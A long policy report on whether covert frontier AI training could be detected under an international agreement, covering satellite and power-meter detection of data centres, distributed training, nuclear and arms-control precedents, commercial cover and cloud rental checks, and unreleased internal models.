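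Some large data centres also lack the usual outward signs. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. In the meantime, thermal images might help identify them. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can map heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such images on data centres.

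Secret data centres are harder to detect in China. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres there in 2023, so a hidden one would be hard to pick out. Substations in China often stand inside a rectangular building, which hides one of the features analysts look for. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* notes that the authorities tightly control dissent, so residents are less likely to complain publicly about a site, as Memphis residents did about turbines. The same report describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge. An analyst who had studied only American sites might not recognise it as a data centre.

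Still, Epoch AI measured Horinger in detail. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. In May they counted it as operational because they saw cars outside and coloured streaks on the fans, which appear when the blades are moving as a satellite takes its picture. According to Xataka, the cooling equipment implied 286 MW for the campus, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. But Huawei had announced the site and the local government had published a completion notice for one building, neither of which would happen with a covert project.

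Estimates of China's total compute are too rough to reveal a secret site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or could use remotely, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from demand and got nearly the same number, but only by assuming that 20 per cent of installed chips are in use at any moment. Assuming 10 per cent gives 5.6 million, and 30 per cent gives 1.9 million. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, including about a million through foreign cloud services, according to the Russian news site ServerNews. Some of the difference may be due to growth, but a cluster of 100,000 H100e could still easily go unnoticed within the margin of error.

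### What the chips are doing

Analysts who find a 200 MW data centre and measure it correctly still cannot tell from an image whether its chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers or forecasting the weather, because the cooling fans run in every case. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company uses a site it has fully analysed, since AI developers rent compute from owners such as Oracle and Amazon under deals that are often secret. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use its Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia only to run finished models, but the building would look the same if it trained models there instead.

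Outsiders have trouble checking a company's claims even when the company wants to be believed. The Chinese firm Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China had to use company disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data to assess whether this was technically plausible.

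Electricity use over time may give better evidence. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect such training, and that hiding from the meter is expensive. It cites an experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on the chips' own power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, although some evasive strategies still worked.

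The facility meter is also triggered by other work that draws power in a similar pattern to AI training. It can't show whether the agreement allows a particular training run. Somebody also has to install it, so it would help at a declared site or where the power company cooperates.

### Research on eight chips

The smallest row of the table matters because about half of the algorithmic innovations in Barnett's study needed less than 8 H100e, which a single server can provide. The Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained a model to analyse satellite images on 16 of Nvidia's older A800 chips, or roughly 5 H100e, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*. The hardware became public through a research paper about the model.

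Barnett's result does not show that a team with eight chips could make half the progress of a leading laboratory, because it counts innovations, and the ones that needed more compute may have mattered more. Scher argues that small experiments can mislead, citing the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer and a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A small team could therefore waste years on ideas that fail at scale, or discard a good idea because it showed no benefit on eight chips.

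It is unclear how much a shortage of compute would slow research, and Scher notes that earlier studies disagree. AI systems that do research might learn more from each experiment, or they might generate more ideas that need large experiments to test.

A covert project might therefore have a long phase that no outsider can see and a short phase that needs a large cluster. With 100,000 H100e, a run of 10^26 operations would take about a month in practice. If the project's owner already has a declared cluster of that size, inspectors have no new building to find, and detection depends on whether they know what the cluster computes that month.

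### Smaller and scattered projects

Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. Ordinarily, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, calculates changes to the model's parameters, and exchanges those changes with the other groups before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. If a step takes five seconds, the link between two sites has to carry about 3.2 terabits a second, which would require an exceptional connection.

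Low-bandwidth methods let each site work alone for many steps before sharing its results. If the sites exchanged results once every 500 steps, the same link would carry only about 6 gigabits a second. These numbers are illustrative, and the trade-off is that each operation may contribute less to training when sites rarely share results.

Scher and Thiergart think that facilities with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Twenty sites, each with computing power equivalent to 5,000 H100 chips, would match one site with 100,000. With the newest chips, each small site would draw only about 4 MW, compared with 85 MW for the single large one. They therefore recommend concentrating on tracking chips rather than trying to detect secret data centres.

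But twenty sites also need twenty power connections and twenty sets of local staff. If watchers had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 1 per cent per site, the chance would be 18 per cent. Even then, the site would look like a small commercial data centre, and they might not realise it was part of a larger project.

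It is hard to say how practical this has become in 2026. *How to Catch a GPU*, from July, lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that make enforcement harder, but leaves open how fast it is advancing. Scher suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on decentralised training, because such research would endanger verification. Companies that don't need secrecy still concentrate their chips at large sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But that is little evidence about what a determined state could do with many small sites.

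Better algorithms also shrink a project by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, work that now needs 100,000 H100e would need 12,500 after three years and fewer than 800 after seven. An agreement with a fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering the systems it was meant to prevent. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more hard-to-find sites under the agreement.

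The evidence on the current rate is indirect. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI, yet the leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. This is partly due to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better algorithms. It does suggest that a project can stay fairly close to the frontier with much less compute if others are advancing the frontier and sharing access to the results. A covert project would not have that help under a worldwide halt.

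Better chips have a similar effect. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data centre doubles every ten months, more slowly than the record for compute. The two trends imply that power per H100e at the largest sites falls by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, which would reduce power per H100e from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW.

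Analysts can estimate a building's power use from its cooling equipment, but chips are becoming more efficient, so an inconspicuous building can hold more compute every year. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e with the chips at Horinger, 12,000 with those at Colossus 2 and 23,000 with the mix that Epoch AI expects at Omaha in 2028. American export controls keep China on less efficient chips, which has the side effect of making a secret Chinese project somewhat easier to see.

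### Which sizes show from outside

A new site with the equivalent of 500,000 or more H100 chips would be extremely difficult to hide, although a government could still lie about its purpose. Such a site needs hundreds of megawatts of power and usually takes a year or more to build, and there are few buildings like it in the world.

Whether a site with 100,000 H100e can stay secret depends on who is looking and how hard the owner tries to hide it. With the newest chips, such a site needs less than 100 MW, and researchers working from open sources miss many data centres in that range. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a facility of this size as difficult to conceal, but does not rule it out. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and informants, so they probably do better than Epoch AI, but nobody outside them knows how much better.

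A data centre with 10,000 H100e is close to the smallest that can be identified in satellite images. In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes this to cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. However, this was a single small test, and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings.

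Below that size, the external signs soon disappear. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Eight chips have no external signature worth looking for. Aircraft could take closer pictures if the host country let them fly, but the pictures would show the same ordinary equipment. There are also more sites to check at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

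This creates a problem for the stricter proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that specify a limit on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^27 would occupy 100,000 H100s at full speed for about four months, so satellites could help a good deal in enforcing that limit. A run of 10^24 would take the same four months on only 100 H100s, which would fit in the container that satellites cannot distinguish from any other.

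State and company sites leave much the same physical traces, since a chiller gives off the same heat on an army base as in a business park. But a government can more easily limit records and leaks. A private developer may need permits, lenders and a tax agreement, while a government can exempt its own site from the permits, pay from a secret budget and prosecute anyone who talks. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of today's level, but such a law would do little to discourage researchers whose own government had ordered the work.

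A company's large data centre is therefore usually easier to find than a military site, but it also has a legitimate reason to exist, and outsiders will struggle to show that its chips are doing anything forbidden. A military site with 100 MW of cooling and no customers would be harder to explain if someone found it.

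## Hiding a project in a state facility

A government can use its budget, land, courts and border officials to hide a data centre, and no company has all of these. But foreign intelligence services have spent decades watching the places where governments keep secrets. Several countries have tried to hide nuclear plants from these services, and those attempts provide some evidence of how long a state facility can stay secret.

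### What a government controls

A classified budget could pay for a fairly large cluster. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence spending, which was a little over $100 billion in 2024, but not what the money buys. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would have cost about $3 billion, or 3 per cent of that total.

Closed military land keeps out journalists, neighbours and planning officials. A government can also withhold electricity records and, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, keep surveillance aircraft out of its airspace.

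A state facility may not need power from the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But very few countries have such reactors, and building one on land would itself be conspicuous.

Putting a data centre underground hides the building from satellites, but not the digging or the heat. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for detecting underground work may not distinguish a data centre from other construction. Foreign analysts could therefore find the site and mistake it for a command bunker.

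Governments also control their own customs records, which analysts often use to trace restricted goods. They can divide secret work so that few of the people involved understand what they are building.

### What works against secrecy

Foreign analysts already know where most military bases and weapons laboratories are, and they compare new images of them with old ones. A new cooling plant at a weapons laboratory will probably get more attention than the same plant in a business park.

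Secret projects also buy things from people who have no stake in keeping the secret. Iran got its centrifuge designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which Western intelligence services eventually penetrated.

The number of staff may matter most in keeping a project secret. If each person who knows about it has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of revealing it to a rival, by accident or on purpose, the yearly chance of exposure is about 1 per cent with a dozen people, 18 per cent with 200, and 63 per cent with 1,000.

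The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people. It stayed secret from the public and from most of Congress, but two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. So a government can hide a project from its own citizens and still fail to hide it from its main rival.

The measures Scher considers include sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project, and lie detection for officials who would probably know of one. Both would need the host government's consent, so they would be far more useful against a rogue company than against a state.

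### How long nuclear sites stayed secret

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep the promise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the treaty. None of them acquired a weapon while still a member, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities without the inspectors noticing.

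The inspectors' original agreements focused on declared sites. According to Baker, the negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report undeclared ones. The table gives approximate dates for four once-secret sites or programmes that are now well known, and for an Argentine plant outside the NPT.

| Site or programme | Work began | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came out |
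|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | 1978 | 1983 | 5 | The government announced it |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exile group announced it |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli and American intelligence |

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that bombs need. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited. Iraq also enriched uranium with large electromagnetic separators. Few analysts were looking for this method because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War. The programme became known only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.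 An Iraqi defector helped them understand what they were looking for.

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. The facility was a centrifuge plant with large underground halls. Iran replied that construction alone had broken no rule, because its agreement required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement would have the same gap if owners had to register a data centre only when the chips arrived.

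Iran built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Fordow's size was evidence that it was meant for weapons, because it had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which is far too few to fuel power stations but could produce enough material for about one bomb a year.

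Syria's reactor at Al Kibar stood near the Euphrates in the eastern desert, according to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described it as capable of producing plutonium. American officials had been collecting information about nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since 2001, but they did not conclude that the building was a reactor until spring 2007, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. An official quoted by Mother Jones said that Syria completed the reactor that summer and that it was close to operating. Israel destroyed it on 6 September.

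Intelligence agencies found the reactor after about six years of construction, with a few months to spare. The United States then kept its intelligence secret for seven months, partly to avoid provoking Syria to retaliate (The Washington Times, 2008). The IAEA took several years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Israel could act without public proof, but treaty members would probably want some before they punished anyone.

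Argentina began its secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and only about a dozen people knew of the whole project, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*. A former Argentine official recalled that an American embassy attaché asked to visit the site because of satellite images, but his hosts camouflaged everything and he learned nothing. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments did not mention it. The enriched uranium was probably for naval propulsion, so even a correct report of a secret enrichment plant could have led analysts to conclude wrongly that Argentina was building weapons.

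These cases allow a very rough estimate of h, the yearly rate at which watchers find a secret project. The five sites stayed hidden for 25 years in total. Watchers discovered four of them, or about 0.16 a year, and Argentina announced the fifth itself. At that rate, watchers would have a 15 per cent chance of catching a one-year project and a 55 per cent chance of catching a five-year project.

Five famous cases are not a representative sample. Any undiscovered project would lower the estimate, but intelligence services often know about a site before anyone announces it, which would raise it. Baker expects few undiscovered weapons programmes, because states that succeed in building weapons usually want others to know and new governments often reveal what their predecessors did. Allison and Herzog question whether nuclear programmes will remain as detectable, now that simulation and precision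 manufacturing are easier to obtain.

### The programme that did not exist

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

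This mistake was easier to make because inspectors had already missed a large programme in Iraq, which gave analysts reason to think that a clean report meant little. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also suggests that Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons in order to deter Iran, which would have made an honest denial hard to distinguish from a lie.

AI chips would create many more disputes like the one over the tubes. If a government finds a rival's army buying 20,000 chips through an intermediary, the chips may be for a covert AI project, or for translation software that the army doesn't want to publicize.

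### How often intelligence services are right

In the largest count of such judgements, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2021) examined American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the 199 specific enough to score, close to 80 per cent were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960, which he attributes to learning from early failures.

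The figures in his *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* also make it possible to work out separate rates for misses and false alarms:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when a country did pursue weapons | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| False alarm when it did not | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

The analysts improved because they wrongly suspected fewer countries of wanting the bomb, and apparently not because they got better at recognising the ones that did.

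The assessments concern intentions, so these rates don't give the chance of finding a hidden building. The rates also count the same countries repeatedly, and West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the 199 assessments. American reconnaissance satellites began taking pictures around the time accuracy improved, but Miller doubts that they explain the improvement. The satellites mostly photographed other countries' programmes, and analysts could not tell from pictures of India's nuclear facilities whether India would build a bomb.

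*Misunderestimation* (2006), an unpublished conference paper, reached a gloomier conclusion. It covers sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and finds that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The two results are compatible, because Miller's sample includes many countries that never wanted a bomb, while the conference paper looks only at states that tried and measures how well analysts judged their programmes. An agency can know that a programme exists and still misjudge its progress by years.

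Governments can also underestimate a secret project's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies had thought 1953 the most likely date, and the Manhattan Project's director, Leslie Groves, had predicted that it would take twenty years.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs from the 1960s to the 1980s. It gives no overall error rate, and two countries are too few to calculate one. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test, but acknowledged that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. Neither the British nor the Americans gave warning before India exploded a nuclear device underground in 1974. The study finds that the agencies did not habitually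 exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. Many officials already think of AI as a race, so they may be especially prone to false alarms about it.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that AI work does not. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. After a forbidden training run, the owner can copy the model to a disk and return the chips to ordinary use, leaving no residue for inspectors to find. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres.

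A large civilian industry may also make a secret project easier to detect. In separate work on nuclear energy, Miller argues that a civilian programme has this effect on a parallel weapons programme. A civilian AI industry employs many people who might notice a secret project, but it also gives a government thousands of ordinary reasons to own chips. The net effect is uncertain, though it probably favours the state hiding the project.

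AI chips are harder to make in secret than enriched uranium. Iraq could build its own uranium separators, but according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. A state would have to buy its chips or divert them from a known factory, which is much easier for a country with its own chip industry, such as China.

A bigger worry is how little time watchers may have. They had six years to find Al Kibar. Large data centres often take years to build too, but SpaceXAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months. If watchers found AI projects at the rough rate for nuclear projects, 0.16 discoveries a year, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding one in four months.

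Informants would probably matter in AI inspections, as they have in nuclear ones. An exile group exposed Natanz, a defector helped to explain Iraq's programme, and Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites. An AI inspectorate would depend on such sources at least as much, since it would have less physical evidence to find.

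### How large a government project could be

Governments already own some large AI-capable computers. One is El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI training, and could in principle perform 10^26 operations in under a month. Its location is public, but its main work is classified, so an outsider could not easily rule out a forbidden training run there.

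In October 2025 the Department of Energy and Nvidia announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (more than 200,000 H100e) for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A month later Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, including for secret work. China publishes less than the US about its fastest supercomputers. Its state-owned firms, such as China Telecom, also run large commercial data centres, which makes the distinction between company and government sites less clear.

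A crash programme could be much larger. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a US project that pools private companies' compute and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak, about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They estimate that by the end of 2027 it could have 27 million H100e and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

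They estimate that this would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. The true figure would probably be much higher, because their calculation assumes that chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed draw only 40 per cent of their peak power. Without that assumption, the result is 18.5 gigawatts. At the ratio of Colossus 2, the chips would need about 23 gigawatts before cooling.

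No government could hide a project like that, because it would take most of the country's AI chips away from companies whose customers would notice within hours. But if an agreement had stopped everyone else, a covert project would not need to be nearly as large. A cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would be unremarkable in an open race, might then be enough to win.

Even the smaller project would depend on private companies. They design the chips, employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models, and keep many of their methods unpublished. A government would have to hire their staff or compel them to help, and colleagues and rivals might notice the departures.

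Rivals may also be watching those companies already. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but if it is even partly true, a government that moves a laboratory's staff into a sealed facility may bring spies in with them.

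## Hiding a project in a private company

A private company cannot close the airspace over its facilities or jail an employee for leaking secrets. But it has an ordinary reason to own AI chips, and usually no one asks it to justify them further.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on the technology's physical properties, its development and deployment, and how fast its owners could convert a civilian version to military use. The uses of AI chips would be hard to tell apart on all of these criteria, since the same machines can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

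Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. States failed to agree on limits for almost all of the technologies that were widely used across the economy and had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones, such as drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish in this way, but it has few uses, so states could tolerate intensive inspections. AI looks more like drones, since it is both hard to distinguish and widely used.

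### Four ways to involve a company

A developer might exceed a training limit without telling its government. From outside, it would look like its competitors, which also buy chips, hire researchers and say little about either. Its staff and its accounts are most likely to expose it. An accountant may notice that the company has paid for far more computing than its products would need, or an engineer who knows about the project may take a job with a rival. The company's next product may also be better than permitted training could have made it. The company's own government can also demand answers. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that an American law, the Defense Production Act, gives the president broad authority to find out what any company in the field is doing, though this helps only if officials think to ask.

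When a state hides an AI project in a private company, some of its officials know about the project. The company may have real customers and products, and state investment is weak evidence of a secret project because many governments own shares in technology companies. Foreign analysts would look for a company that makes no commercial sense, has much more compute than its customers could use, or employs people from weapons laboratories. But heavy losses would not be strong evidence either, because many legitimate AI companies lose amounts of money that would look suspicious in other industries.

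Forbidden work can also take place on a declared commercial cluster, whose location and chip count inspectors already know. At Colossus 2, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 7 per cent of the chips for a month, or all of them for two days. The building would look the same, so inspectors would need to look for evidence in the records of which jobs ran on which chips, in any gap between the hours the chips ran and the hours customers paid for, and perhaps in the pattern of the site's electricity use.

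The remaining option is to rent compute, perhaps through intermediaries, so that the forbidden project owns no chips. In 2025 the Shanghai company INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A server maker had sold them to an Indonesian telecoms company, which hosted them for INF Tech. The arrangement was legal, and each party had a normal commercial reason to take part. Rental is common, and the Institute for Progress estimates that foreign cloud services supply about a fifth of China's compute.

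### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It could check its customers' identities as banks do, and report unusually large jobs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

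Such checks work best for big runs, because big runs are expensive. The table assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour and works at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Training run (operations) | H100 hours | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^21 | 690 | $1,400 |

Few customers spend $139 million on one job, and a provider would want to know a good deal about any that did. A bill of $1.4 million is normal for a well-funded startup, and a graduate student could pay $1,400 by credit card. About half of the algorithmic innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than roughly the amount of compute in the last row.

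Even for large jobs, a provider learns little from the name on a contract if the customer is a new company with a nominee director. It would have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, which banks have struggled to do for decades under far more legal pressure. Providers also seldom see what a customer's code does, and the prospect of a sale gives them a reason not to ask. If a customer splits its work among several providers, each sees only part of it. An inspectorate would need figures from all the large providers to work out the total, including providers in countries that have not joined the agreement.

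### Three precedents

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines, tanks and military aircraft. German companies kept up the skills to build them by working abroad. In 1922 Krupp and other shipbuilders opened a design office in The Hague, with secret support from the German navy. The office sold submarine designs to foreign navies, which gave German engineers practice and produced working prototypes. A Finnish yard launched one of these in 1933, and Germany based its first new submarines on it. The first entered service in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again.

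In 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers agreed to build planes near Moscow with secret money from the German army, and it produced more than a hundred there. After the company and the army quarrelled about money, Junkers set out its complaints in a memorandum that reached members of parliament, and the Manchester Guardian published the story in December 1926. The following year a Berlin newspaper investigated a film company's odd finances and found that a naval captain had been funding it from a secret account.

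These were real private companies with their own reasons to stay in the arms business, but the state paid for much of the work and wanted the results. Both exposures came from business trouble, which a military laboratory would not have had. The exposures did little good, and the Allies still withdrew their inspectors from Germany in January 1927, a few weeks after the Junkers story broke.

Biopreparat was always a state programme, though it had the form of a civilian organisation. The Soviet government founded it in 1973, a year after signing the convention that bans biological weapons. It made vaccines and other medical products while developing anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By the late 1980s it had roughly 30,000 employees at some 40 sites. Western agencies suspected a Soviet weapons programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They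 did not grasp its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied that there was a weapons programme.

The network that A. Q. Khan used to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea relied on private engineers and trading companies in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East who worked for money. Khan himself ran a Pakistani state laboratory, and how much his government knew about his exports remains in dispute. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found the parts on board. Khan confessed on television in February 2004,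 about 16 years after the first sale to Iran.

Under commercial cover, Junkers's aircraft project stayed hidden for about 4 years, and Biopreparat and Khan's exports for 16 years each. Three discoveries in 36 years is about 0.08 a year, half the rate for the five nuclear sites. At that rate, watchers would have a 34 per cent chance of catching a five-year project, compared with 55 per cent at the rate for the nuclear sites. Three famous cases are weak evidence. One dates from before satellites, and American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network by about 2000, well before they acted. Still, there is no reason in these cases to think that a company is a worse place to hide a project than a military base.

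These cases suggest that commercial cover works when the company also does real business. Biopreparat made real vaccines, and the Malaysian company had other customers. An inspector who asked either company what it did would have heard a true but incomplete answer.

### How secretive the industry already is

AI companies keep much secret for lawful reasons, so secrecy is a poor sign of guilt. In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his farm in Mason County, Kentucky. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it or himself, and he asked Grosser to sign a confidentiality agreement before learning more. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed confidentiality agreements and dealt with what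 appeared to be shell companies. A separate study found confidentiality agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres.

Suppose every forbidden project in Virginia used a confidentiality agreement, and 81 per cent of lawful projects did too. By Bayes' rule, an investigator who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a project was forbidden should raise that to 1.2 per cent after finding an agreement.

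Sometimes even the purpose of the building is secret. According to a local environmental group, residents of Farmington, Minnesota, learned that a planned project was a data centre only after six months of planning. In Arizona, an agreement with Pima County kept Tucson's leaders uninformed about a project until late in the process, although the city's utilities would have supplied the project's water and power.

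But these arrangements hid the buyer's identity better than they hid the project. A leak to a local news outlet revealed the Arizona project, and a public records request by NBC News produced a county memo that named Amazon as the company behind it. In Kentucky, Kainz found a power cooperative's records that mentioned a new customer with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load". A foreign intelligence service could have read both the memo and the records. For a large site, commercial secrecy may therefore delay discovery by months and leave outsiders unsure whose chips are inside and what they are for.

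Companies rarely publish how many chips they own. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI used images of the power equipment and earlier tweets from Elon Musk to estimate that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. Such an estimate would be harder to make for a company whose owner disclosed less.

A startup may not even need a product to explain its spending. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, enough to buy 100,000 H100e at the prices used earlier. Nothing suggests that the company has done anything improper. But its funding shows that investors will back a small group of famous researchers on this scale without seeing a product for years,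 so a lack of products would not alert anyone.

### Models that stay inside

The best recent evidence on internal deployment comes from mathematics, where OpenAI has announced results from models that nobody outside the company could use. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, to work on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI announced the results around 1 August. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the start of the public rollout to 3 September, so OpenAI had been using the model for at least a month before release.

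OpenAI already had a better model than GPT-6 Astra. On 8 September, it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI described the system's model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and still in training. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and finished on 5 September, so they must have started before the public could use Astra.

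On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to the same internal model. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the model was still not public. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers after experts found a significant error. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes it from the unreleased systems.

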